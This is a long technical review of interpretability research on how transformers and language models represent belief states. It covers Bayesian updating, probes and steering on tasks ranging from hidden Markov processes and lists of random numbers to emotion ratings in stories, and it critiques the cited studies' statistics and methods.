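Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, computing each belief from the one before, but an attention layer processes all positions at once and reads each earlier symbol separately. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that one such layer can start from the long-run average belief and add a correction for each earlier symbol, equal to the change that symbol would justify if it were the only one observed.

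In the two-state example, the correction for a single x is 0.18, and it shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each further step. After two x's, adding the corrections gives 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.83, while the exact belief is 0.78. After four x's, it gives 1.04, which can't be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.84. The sums are too high because a second x is less informative after a first.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximation in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The attention head gave each symbol a vector pointing towards one corner of a triangle. Its attention fell with each step back by a constant factor, which matched the one the theory predicts from the process's transition probabilities. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal visibly different from the fractal of correct beliefs. The MLP block then warped the activations into nearly the correct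 shape. The theory's prediction for the shape just after attention fitted best when each state emitted its own symbol 20–60% of the time.

The theory also predicts when one attention head isn't enough. If the hidden state usually changes at every step, a symbol from one step ago is evidence against the state it's associated with, and a symbol from two steps ago is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't alternate the sign of its contributions. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the triangle and made worse predictions. With two heads, one contributed the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

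In a larger model, a trajectory with an orderly shape that disagrees with Bayes' rule may reflect an unfinished calculation that later layers complete. Checking several layers helps rule this out before concluding that the model updates incorrectly.

### Other shapes and several beliefs at once

Beliefs can also form shapes other than a triangle, which a search for triangles alone would miss. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on a process called the Bloch Walk, which no hidden Markov process with finitely many states can generate. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes the process compactly, although the data and the networks are ordinary. In that description, an optimal observer's summary of the past is a point on a disc. Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned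 the disc, and their activations fitted it much better than the beliefs of a finite approximation.

The size of the simplex is a more serious obstacle to applying the theory to language. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the simplex for natural language, or even for a realistic board game, would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A model could use fewer dimensions by tracking independent facts separately. Suppose a story gives unrelated clues about the weekday and about which of three people is speaking. A joint belief over the 21 combinations needs 20 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the weekday and the speaker need only 6 + 2 = 8.

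Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with five independent processes, three versions of Mess3 and two Bloch Walks. They gave every combination of the five outputs its own token, 432 in all, so the five parts weren't visible in the tokens themselves. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 10 in total. After training, 11 principal components explained 95% of the variance in the activations, compared with about 100 before training. The main networks had only 120 numbers per activation, too few for the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Each process had its own roughly two-dimensional subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

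They then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavier noise the activations later expanded into more dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for separate parts. Networks might instead learn the largest regularities first, which here are those of the separate processes. Either way, the result makes it more plausible that a large model has many small belief spaces that researchers can study one at a time.

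### Beliefs that are readable without training or without use

A successful probe doesn't show that training put the belief in the activations. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and six symbols, at three levels of difficulty. The networks predicted nearly as well as an exact observer, and linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with R² values of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78. But probes on an untrained transformer of the same design did almost exactly as well. Probes given only the last four symbols did about as well at the easiest level and better at the two harder ones. A transformer with random weights still mixes recent symbols into each activation, and a linear probe can often estimate the belief well from them.

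Riechers and colleagues had reported the opposite, that random networks did not produce the expected shapes. Differences in the length of the processes' memory may explain part of the disagreement. The influence of a past state is multiplied by about 0.65 at each step in the four-state process and by 0.85 in the 2024 version of Mess3. After four steps, 17% of the influence remains in the four-state process and 52% in Mess3, so the last few symbols are a much better substitute for the full history in the four-state process. Processes in which old evidence still matters are therefore a more demanding test.

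The probe can also read directions that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, re-examined the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues trained. An ordinary regression probe again recovered the triangle almost perfectly. But when they moved the activations along the probe's directions from one belief to another, the transformer's predictions barely changed.

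The formula for the regression explains why. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight that the probe gives to each component is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of activations and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight. For example, a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 give a weight of 10, while a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 give only 0.25. If λ/n is 0.01, the first weight falls to 0.10 and the second stays at about 0.25. In the Mess3 transformer, one component with almost no variance received 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

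Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the one whose directions best steered the output. The error between the steered and correct predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. But the triangle this probe recovered was visibly distorted, and its error in the beliefs was about 40 times that of the ordinary probe. So the transformer uses a representation of belief, but some of the fine detail in the ordinary probe's more accurate reconstruction comes from directions that have no effect on the transformer's predictions.

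Even when a belief affects the output, the network could have computed it either by updating the previous belief, as an exact observer does, or by estimating it from a fixed window of recent symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, examined this in ordinary language models, which had to infer the process from a single long sequence in the prompt. The predictions of 12 models generally approached those of an exact observer as the sequence grew. In Qwen3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered a noisy version of the belief triangle.

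Dai and colleagues compared several candidate algorithms by replacing parts of Qwen's activations with values from another sequence and checking whether the prediction changed as each algorithm implied. The algorithm that matched best overall was a weighted combination of the last few symbols, with the weights learned from the prompt. They conclude that the models use a finite window to approximate exact inference, even where a longer memory would predict better.

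Probes also read beliefs that had no effect on the prediction. When old evidence mattered, probes could read the belief in Qwen's first three layers, but replacing the entire activation there didn't redirect the prediction, possibly because later layers can still collect the evidence from earlier positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, probes read the correct belief well, but replacing the activations didn't redirect the prediction at any layer.

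### When the process is unknown

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text, such as stories and conversations, so there is no exact belief to use as the regression target. Infinitely many hidden Markov processes can also generate the same text, so the hidden states depend partly on which description is chosen. Series of numbers drawn from a known distribution avoid the problem, because a pretrained model's estimate of their mean can be checked against an exact value.

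As a compromise, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one known hidden variable to otherwise natural text. Gemma 2 2B generated 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea could calculate the probability of every token under each direction, and so could compute the correct belief about the active direction exactly at every token.

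A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained only on this text. A probe predicted the exact belief from its activations with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable direction was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact observer. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 could come from learning the ring. This difference disappeared before the first change in each document, as expected, because the ring gives no information there.

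Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states lay on a ring. The average activations for each state formed a ring in the correct order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a change, the activations still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so neighbouring averages are pulled together. Using only text from before the first change removed the visible ring. A ring-shaped pattern still accounted for 38% of the variance among the averages, compared with a mean of 2/7, or about 29%, across all possible orders. The excess is modest, but the true order scored highest of all 2,520 possible orders, and it had no such advantage in the control models. A plot alone would therefore have been misleading both before and after the correction, even though the ring was planted.

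Without a planted variable, researchers have to search for candidate beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped the learned features of Gemma 2 9B by direction and found 13 candidate groups whose activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. Several features can cover a triangle without representing a mixture of possibilities, so Levinson tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one set of examples, and none of the three randomly assembled groups did.

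Only one of the five also responded well to steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, and steering towards a corner produced matching text with a score of 0.42, compared with up to 0.36 for the random groups. But it passed the prediction test only near the corners and failed in the interior, where the model would be uncertain between the possibilities and a belief should be most useful. It may therefore represent grammatical person without representing uncertainty about it.

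## Following a numerical estimate when the evidence changes

Researchers can study an existing language model using lists of random numbers whose source they know exactly. If the numbers come from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the mean and standard deviation (spread) describe that source completely. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 such lists, changed the source partway through, and tracked the model's predictions and activations.

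### A prediction for every possible number

Sarfati and colleagues prompted the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with a list of integers separated by commas and no instructions. They kept the integers between 0 and 999 because the Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for each of these. At every comma, the model therefore gives a probability to each possible next number in one step, which lets researchers calculate the mean and spread of the predicted distribution.

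They also read the activations at the commas. The token there is always the same, so any difference between the activations at two commas has to come from the numbers before them or from their position in the list.

The predictions start close to uniform over all the integers. After about 100 numbers they closely match the source, even though 100 numbers with a spread of 100 leave most of the possible values unseen. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the model has a prior favoring normally distributed data.

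The spread of a prediction needs careful interpretation. After 100 numbers from a source with a spread of 100, a good observer knows the mean to within about 10 (100/√100), but should still predict the next number with a spread of about 100. In general,

variance of the prediction = average variance of the source + variance due to uncertainty about its mean

A wide prediction can therefore reflect a source that really is wide, or uncertainty about where a narrow source lies.

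### Earlier work on the path of predictions

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, had already studied how predictions approach the source distribution in LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral. They used two-digit numbers and combined the probabilities for the first and second digits into a distribution over 100 values. They repeated this after each number and plotted the resulting distributions as a path, using a version of PCA that preserves Hellinger distances. For normal and uniform sources, two dimensions captured about 90% of the variation.

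That percentage is not very informative alone, since the first two components of a long random walk capture 76%. Comparing LLaMA-2 with two standard statistical methods is more informative. One was a histogram that starts with one imaginary observation in each of its 100 bins. After 200 real numbers, a third of its estimate still comes from those imaginary observations, so it approaches the source slowly. The other was kernel density estimation, which places a small hump on each observed number and averages the humps. LLaMA-2's path ran between theirs.

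Liu and colleagues closely imitated LLaMA-2's predictions by adjusting the width and shape of the humps at each step. The best-fitting width shrank much faster than the textbook rule of n^(−1/5), under which it would fall to about a third of its starting value over 200 numbers. Because they refitted both settings at every step, the fit describes the predictions compactly but is only suggestive evidence about the model's algorithm. The method also worked for irregular, randomly generated sources, but the paths for those no longer fitted into a few dimensions, so the earlier paths were simple partly because of the sources chosen.

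These results also suggest that a model could produce bell-shaped predictions by smoothing, without any bias towards normal distributions, because averaging humps tends to produce a bell shape whatever the source. When the source was a wide uniform distribution, LLaMA-2's predictions first approached the nearest normal distribution and stayed near it for a while, then moved towards the uniform one. Enough data can therefore overcome any bias towards normal distributions.

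### A curve for the mean and a curve for the spread

Liu and colleagues examined only outputs. Sarfati and colleagues looked for corresponding shapes in the activations. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 with the spread fixed at 100, then varied the spread from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. At layer 14, near the end of the network, the activations formed two smooth curves that bent considerably and ran in perpendicular directions. The output distributions formed similar curves. Several other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families also had similar curves, which were clearer in deeper layers.

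Some of this order is unavoidable, because sources with similar means call for similar predictions, so activations close to the output should be similar too. The arrangement is mainly useful for tracking how the model's estimate moves when the evidence changes.

### From 300 to 700

In the main experiment, the first 1,000 numbers came from a source with mean 300 and spread 100. The mean then jumped to 700 and the spread stayed the same. The mean of the predictions moved quickly to 700. Their spread widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. (The time axis counts numbers, so this probably means 300 numbers and not 150 numbers with their commas.)

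The activations left the region they had occupied before the switch, crossed an area associated with wide predictions, and settled in a second region. If they had only moved along the curve for the mean, the spread would have stayed at 100 throughout. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide phase as uncertainty about the source.

The mean and spread alone can't confirm that interpretation. Suppose an observer gives equal odds to the old source and the new one. The observer's prediction has a mean of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²) ≈ 224, but a single wide source centred on 500 could have the same mean and spread. The shape of the full prediction would help to distinguish the two cases, because the undecided observer's prediction has two peaks, at about 300 and 700, and the probability of 500 is only about a quarter of that at either peak.

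### An observer who assumes one fixed source

Sarfati and colleagues compared Llama with a Bayesian observer who assumes that every number comes from the same normal distribution, with an unknown mean and spread. If the observer has only weak initial expectations, the predicted mean is close to the average of all the numbers so far. With n₁ numbers from the old source, n₂ from the new one and t = n₁ + n₂,

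mean ≈ (300n₁ + 700n₂)/t

spread ≈ √(100² + 400²n₁n₂/t²)

The second formula adds the variance within each source to the variance created by mixing sources whose means are 400 apart. After 100 numbers from the new source, n₁ = 1,000, n₂ = 100 and t = 1,100. The mean is (300,000 + 70,000)/1,100 ≈ 336, and the spread is √(10,000 + 160,000 × 0.0826) ≈ 152. This observer would need 39,000 numbers from the new source to reach a mean of 690.

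Llama's predictions change much faster than this observer's, so the observer doesn't describe them. Llama could still be doing some form of Bayesian updating, because this observer assumes that the source never changes, and one that allowed for changes would also update quickly.

Another possibility is simple forgetting, where an observer multiplies the weight of all earlier numbers by a factor γ whenever a new one arrives. If the history before the switch is long, the old source carries γᵏ of the total weight in the estimate after k numbers from the new source. The table compares the fixed-source observer with a forgetting observer whose γ is 0.98, a value chosen for illustration.

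| Numbers since the switch | Fixed source: mean | Fixed source: spread | Forgetting: mean | Forgetting: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 312 | 121 | 482 | 223 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 | 647 | 169 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 | 699 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 | 700 | 100 |

The forgetting observer reproduces the main pattern in Llama, where the mean moves early and the spread widens, then is nearly back to normal after 300 numbers. Its spread also appears to lag behind its mean. When the mean reaches 690, 10 short of its target, the spread is still 118. The mean and spread can therefore change at different speeds without two separate processes.

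The shape of the path doesn't separate these observers either. If a prediction is any blend of the two sources, its mean m and spread s satisfy

(m − 500)² + s² = 100² + 200²

This is a circular arc that rises from (300, 100) to (500, 224) and falls to (700, 100). Both observers in the table follow it, at different speeds, and so does an observer who knows the two sources but is unsure which one is active. We need to look at the timing to tell them apart.

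### Forgetting old evidence or detecting a change

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that on a simpler task, several models behaved much like an observer who gradually forgets older evidence. The prompt listed 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, then 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. An observer who weighs all 100 flips equally would end with an estimate of about 50% heads. An observer with γ below 1, who gives older flips less weight, fit the models' predictions better, and in some cases almost perfectly.

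The best value of γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2, 0.69 for Mistral 7B and 0.33 for OLMoE. At 0.88, a flip loses half its weight after five or six more flips. Further training to follow instructions lowered the value for Llama to 0.47 but raised it for Mistral to 0.91. These rates don't carry over to every task. With a γ of 0.88, the spread in the number experiment would return almost to 100 within 40 numbers, but Llama 3.2 took about 300 numbers.

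An observer who expects changes works differently. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a standard version, which tracks a probability distribution over the time since the last change. With each new observation, that time either grows by one step or drops to zero. The observer makes a separate estimate for each possible time of the last change, using only the data since then, and averages them:

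prediction = Σₖ αₖmₖ

Here mₖ is the estimate if the last change came after observation k, and αₖ is the current probability of that change point. Suppose the observer knows both sources and expects a switch about once in 1,000 numbers. The number 700 is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as probable under the new source as under the old one. A single 700 therefore raises the odds of a switch from about 1 in 1,000 to about 3 to 1, and a second raises them to about 9,000 to 1.

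If the new source is unfamiliar, the observer can still notice such a large jump within a few numbers, but then needs perhaps a few dozen to estimate the new mean and spread. Llama's estimate of the spread takes much longer to settle, longer even than the 100 or so numbers it takes at the start of a prompt. Llama's estimate of the mean adjusts quickly, which is compatible with an observer who expects changes. But its slow estimate of the spread is hard to explain if that observer is efficient and expects normally distributed sources and rare changes.

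Transformers can learn this kind of averaging. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers to predict outputs from inputs when the linear rule connecting them changed partway through a sequence of 30 examples. When a transformer was given only the interval in which the change could occur, its predictions closely matched the ideal average over possible change points.

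Dudley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. In their construction, attention computes running averages, and the next step multiplies them by the position to get totals. Subtracting the total at a candidate change point from the latest total leaves the total since that point. The remaining layers use these differences to make a prediction for each candidate and weight it by the candidate's probability. Because they trained their transformers on sequences with changes, the results show what the architecture can do but don't show that Llama does it. Still, their comparison observer is a fairer standard for Llama than one who assumes a fixed source.

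Varying the size of the jump would help separate detection from forgetting. After a jump of size Δ, an observer who knows both sources gains an average of Δ²/(2 × 100²) units of log evidence per number, which is 8 for a jump of 400 but only 0.125 for a jump of 50. Overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 takes 6.9 units, so this observer needs about one number to detect the larger jump and about 55 to detect the smaller one. A forgetting observer with γ = 0.98 covers half the distance in about 34 numbers in both cases.

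Long stable stretches provide a second test. The forgetting observer's estimate of the mean keeps varying by about 10, however long the source stays the same, because it uses at most about the last hundred numbers. The estimate of an observer who expects rare changes becomes steadily more precise, with an error of about 3 after 1,000 numbers from one source.

### Faster responses to later switches

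Sarfati and colleagues also ran a sequence of ten blocks of 1,000 numbers each, alternating between the two means. The predictions adjusted faster at later switches, and the activations took a more direct path between the two regions. The researchers call this early evidence that the model learns from the prompt how the source behaves.

Forgetting at a fixed rate can't explain the change, since it would produce the same response at every switch. The fixed-source observer would become slower, because each new number has less effect on a longer average. So the later switches are better evidence of a more flexible process in Llama than the first switch is.

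Two explanations remain for the faster responses. The model may have learned to expect changes, or it may recognise two sources it has already seen. Using a new mean after every switch would distinguish between these explanations. If the responses still became faster, recognition could not be the reason.

The paper also gives two values for the second source's spread, 300 in the text and 100 in the figure caption, and the difference affects how to interpret this experiment. With a mean of 700 and a spread of 300, about 16% of the numbers would exceed 999 and be replaced by 999. The model could then recognise the source from a single 999.

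### Probes that work only nearby

To follow the mean in activations, Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the nine means from 300 to 700. Each classifier has one direction for each mean and predicts the mean whose direction gives the activation the highest score. Accuracy on new activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

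The high accuracy at the first layer suggests a simple mechanism. Every comma starts with the same vector, so the first attention layer must already have collected information from earlier numbers. Averaging their vectors might be enough to estimate the mean well. The early probes therefore reveal little about how the model updates its predictions.

The nine directions also changed gradually with the mean, so neighbouring means had similar directions. Sarfati and colleagues call such a family a linear field probe, a term from Yocum and colleagues, and reported that they could estimate the direction for 350 from those for 300 and 400 without training on 350. An independent reproduction confirmed the gradual change, but its estimated directions matched the trained ones much less closely than reported, even when it used the released code.

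Probes trained on one part of the range did not work well in distant parts. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of higher means. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as a sign of curvature. On a curve, the direction from 300 to 350 differs from the direction from 600 to 650. If the two directions are perpendicular, a probe for the first pair can't separate the second.

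Such a test has to let the decision threshold move. A threshold between 300 and 350 puts 600 and 650 on the same side, so a probe that kept this threshold would fail to separate them whether or not the line bends.

Sarfati and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the family of probe directions occupied. The number rose through the network and dropped at the last layer. In the independent reproduction, the drop disappeared when the probes were trained with a different optimisation method. The drop is therefore at least partly a product of how the probes were trained, which makes it a poor basis for conclusions about the model's last layer.

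### Straight steering and steering along the curve

Sarfati and colleagues next tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by changing activations at the last layer. In the simplest method, they subtracted the centroid (average activation) for 300 from the centroid for 700 and added half the difference to activations for 300. This moved the predicted mean to 500, but the spread became much larger than 100.

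Their explanation is that the curve for the mean bends, so the midpoint between its ends lies away from the activations that normally produce a mean of 500. But leaving the curve doesn't have to widen the prediction. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and applies a linear map, which gives each number a score. The scores determine the probabilities, and for an ideal normal distribution the score of a number x is −(x − mean)²/(2 × 100²), plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

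−(x − 500)²/(2 × 100²) − 2

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100. If the model's predictions had been perfect normal distributions, steering in a straight line at this layer would have worked, if we ignore the normalisation.

The widening therefore suggests that the scores differ from the ideal, plausibly for very unlikely numbers. In an ideal normal distribution with mean 700, the score of 300 is 8 below the peak. Suppose instead that no score falls more than 5 below the peak. The halfway prediction then has a spread of about 220, because numbers near 300 and 700 retain too much probability. This is only an illustration, but it shows how small errors in the tails can matter when steering combines two predictions.

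Sarfati and colleagues then fitted a spline through the centroids and moved the activations along it. The predicted mean rose while the spread stayed much closer to 100. This is useful in practice but weak evidence about how the model calculates. The centroid for 500 helped define the spline, so moving activations to it should produce predictions like those for 500. The test was also run at the last layer, so it can't show whether earlier layers use the curve. Later studies compared straight and curved steering on weekdays, letters and grids.

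Steering with the probe directions was less successful. Moving straight along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again widened the predictions. A probe direction also doesn't specify how far to move, and a step may be too small to do much or so large that it breaks the output. Blending the probe directions so that the direction changed gradually with the target kept the spread steady only while the mean rose from 300 to about 500.

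### Why the two curves don't add

If the mean and spread had independent effects on the activations, the two curves would be enough to predict the activations for any combination. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by starting at a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, then adding the change along each curve:

c(m, s) = c(500, 100) + [c(m, 100) − c(500, 100)] + [c(500, s) − c(500, 100)]

Here c is the centroid for a given mean and spread. Sarfati and colleagues found that the results did not match the centroids they measured directly, and suggest that the mean and spread interact nonlinearly. Perpendicular curves are therefore not enough to show that a model represents two quantities separately.

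The effects of the mean and the spread should interact near the output. In the score for a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, the coefficient of x is m/s². Raising the mean from 500 to 700 increases this coefficient by 0.02 when the spread is 100, four times the increase of 0.005 when the spread is 200. If the activations simply added the two effects, the final linear map would turn this change in the mean into the same change in scores at both spreads. The predictions therefore could not be correct for every combination of mean and spread, again ignoring the normalisation.

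### Replication and scope

The independent reproduction used the same 1-billion-parameter model. Besides the gradual change in probe directions, it reproduced the two curves, the fast change in the mean and slow change in the spread after the switch, the steering results, and the finding that the two curves do not add. Peronnet's interactive notebook, *The Shape of Beliefs*, named after the paper, is a second replication that can run on models with 1 or 3 billion parameters. It also extends the steering experiments to 90 cities and their monuments. Peronnet notes that some settings in the original paper are unclear.

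So far, the evidence for these curves and updates comes from giving lists of numbers to small base models, which have had no further training as assistants. Sarfati and colleagues did not identify the attention heads or neurons that produce the curves. They also caution that ordinary language may lack continuous quantities that are as easy to define and vary as a mean and a spread.

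## Following meaning through stories and ambiguous sentences

Ordinary text has no known source from which to calculate a correct interpretation, so researchers need another way to determine how a model interprets it at each point. Bigelow and colleagues asked a model for ratings as a story unfolded and tested whether its activations predicted those ratings. Without asking the model any questions, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new, then examined what each part tracks.

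### A rating after every sentence

Bigelow and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and short machine-written stories from the SimpleStories collection. They took 2,500 stories for training, 500 in each of five styles such as "adventure" and "tragic", and another 500 for testing. After each sentence, they gave the model the story so far and asked how strongly an emotion applied to it, from 0 to 10, with separate questions for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust.

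The model gives a probability p(i) to each whole number i, and the rating is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

y = (0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 10·p(10)) / 10

If the model gives probability 0.3 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, the rating is 0.69. Bigelow and colleagues treat the six ratings after a sentence as the model's belief state. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, the sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both changes reverse when he frees them.

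The researchers then ran the model on the story text alone and kept the activation at the last token of each sentence. They trained a linear probe to predict each rating from this activation and corrected its systematic errors with a rising curve fitted to the training data. At layer 9, the probes' typical error on the test stories was 0.09.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, an article by the same researchers, gives the probes' accuracy as a reason to trust the ratings, since nobody had asked the model about emotion when its activations were recorded. The accuracy shows that the activations already contained the information needed for the ratings, but not that the model had already judged the story's mood. A linear function may be able to predict a high sadness rating from an activation that records only that someone is alone and trapped in a cave. Comparing these probes with one trained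 on the average word vector of the story so far would show how much of their accuracy comes from sad and happy words.

Whether an error of 0.09 is good depends on how much the ratings vary. The probe explains about 80% of the variance if their standard deviation is 0.2, but only 19% if it is 0.1. A probe could also have a fairly low error by only distinguishing tragic stories from lighthearted ones, without following any story's ups and downs. If the errors at successive sentences are independent, the typical error in the change between them is 0.09 × √2, or about 0.13, so smaller changes would be hard to detect. Testing the probes on changes in the ratings would measure more directly how well they follow a trajectory.

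Bigelow and colleagues found that their map of the activations also reflects how far a story has progressed, so two stories can move in the same direction on it just because both are nearing their ends.

### The comparison with unrelated concepts

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the analysis with six genres and with six concepts chosen to be unrelated to one another, including animals and magic. The probe error was 0.09 for the genres and 0.11 for the unrelated concepts. Layer 9 evidently contains enough information about the stories for a linear probe to extract ratings for many kinds of concept. The low error for emotions is therefore little evidence of a special space for emotions.

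The comparison is slightly uneven because the questions used different scales. The genre scale ran from "not at all" to "the most", while the scale for unrelated concepts ran from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A model might use the middle of a scale differently when rating degree than when rating probability.

The evidence for a shared shape comes from distances between concepts. For each concept, Bigelow and colleagues selected the 1,000 sentences with the highest ratings, taking at most three from any story. They used UMAP to make low-dimensional maps of these sentences' ratings and activations, then averaged the positions of each concept's sentences to get its centroid on each map. The distances between centroids correlated across the two maps at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the unrelated concepts. As described earlier, UMAP can distort distances.

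The figure of 0.71 is high for concepts that supposedly have no common structure. Bigelow and colleagues point out that such concepts can still be correlated in the stories, where animals often talk, which involves magic. The selection of examples may add to this. Suppose a share s of the sentences selected for anger were also selected for sadness. The common sentences cancel when we subtract one centroid from the other, so the distance is 1 − s times what it would be with the unshared sentences alone. This happens on both maps, so concepts that share many examples will look close on both, even if the maps otherwise have little in common. Selecting separate examples for each concept, or different stories for the two maps, would remove this effect.

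Six concepts also give only 15 distances, and splitting the concepts into two groups can account for most of the variation in those distances. Clustering put happiness and surprise in one group and the other four emotions in another. Two maps that agree only on these groups can still have highly correlated distances. For example, if distances are 1 within a group and 3 between groups, plus independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each map, the expected correlation is about 0.92.

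The 15 distances aren't independent either, because moving one centroid changes five of them. A fairer test reassigns the six names on one map in every possible way and counts how often the correlation is at least as high. There are 720 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014, and this test could not produce the p < 0.001 that the paper reports for all three correlations. Even if the distances were independent, a correlation of 0.71 over 15 pairs would have a p-value of about 0.003, so the calculation probably counted some distances more than once.

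Bigelow and colleagues also compared the map of ratings with human judgements of emotion words that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Those judgements place each word by valence, how pleasant the emotion is, and arousal, how energetic it is. Distances in the two maps correlated at 0.93. This is good evidence that the model groups emotion words roughly as people do, though there are again 15 distances. But people judged the words, not these stories, so the correlation doesn't show whether the model's ratings rise and fall at the right sentences. Testing that would require human readers to rate the same stories sentence by sentence.

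### Mixed stories and uncertain readers

A belief state is a probability distribution, but a rating reduces the distribution for each concept to its average. A happiness rating of 0.5 can mean that the model puts all its probability on 5, as it might for a bittersweet story, or that it splits its probability equally between 0 and 10, as it might when the text doesn't make clear whether a character has been rescued or captured. The standard deviation is 0 points in the first case and 5 in the second.

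The full set of probabilities would separate these two cases, and the researchers needed it anyway to calculate the average. Their definition of a belief also loses information by giving each emotion its own distribution. Suppose the last line of a story will make it either happy or sad, with equal probability. Separate distributions for happiness and sadness don't show that one rules out the other. They would be the same if the two emotions varied independently, so that the story could be both happy and sad, or neither.

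The question also concerns only the story so far, so the rating doesn't measure what a reader expects to happen next. A reader may be certain that the story has been sad and still expect a happy ending. The ratings are therefore closer to a running description than to the belief about an unseen quantity in the post-office example. Asking how the story will end and comparing the answers with the actual endings would come closer to testing belief.

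### Steering one emotion changes others

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether the directions they had found affect the ratings by adding vectors to the activations while the model processed a story. They tried the probe directions and difference-in-means vectors, which are the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. Both changed the ratings. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

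The probe directions worked only when the researchers added them at about seven successive layers. When they steered at a single layer, probes at the next few layers showed the effect fading, and the ratings didn't change. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as later layers correcting the intervention. Alternatively, the probe may rely partly on directions that later layers don't use, as Emneby and colleagues found in the small Mess3 transformer. This alternative fits the fact that difference-in-means vectors worked at one layer, since those vectors follow differences that actually occur between texts.

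Steering towards an emotion affected nearby emotions more than distant ones. The size of this spillover had a correlation of 0.65 with closeness on the map of ratings, compared with 0.42 for genres, and the map didn't predict spillover for the unrelated concepts. On average, steering towards an emotion had little effect on emotions in the other group. Difference-in-means vectors produced less spillover than probe directions, but their largest effects on the intended emotion were also smaller.

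The correlations may be somewhat inflated. For genres, the reported p-value of 0.01 fits 36 pairs of concepts better than 30, which suggests that the calculation included the six pairs that match a concept with itself. Those pairs have a distance of zero and usually the largest steering effect.

Spillover can occur without a curved surface. If a linear probe for anger has direction w and the steering vector for sadness is v, adding αv to an activation changes the probe's reading by α(w·v). For positive α, the reading rises whenever w·v is positive, as it probably will be if sad passages are often angry too. The results therefore support the idea that related emotions have related directions, but they don't show that the model's activations move along a particular surface.

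### How much earlier tokens explain

Probes trained on ratings can find only the properties that someone chose to have rated. Lubana and colleagues instead used the fact that much of a text's meaning carries over from one token to the next. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

Besides the rise in dimension with token position described earlier, they found that the similarity between activations a fixed number of tokens apart depends on their position in the text. The statistics of the activations therefore change as a text goes on.

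They next measured how much of an activation lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. They subtracted the average activation at that position, projected the current activation onto the span of the previous w activations, and calculated the share of variance across texts that the projection retained. With w = 500, the share reached 80%.

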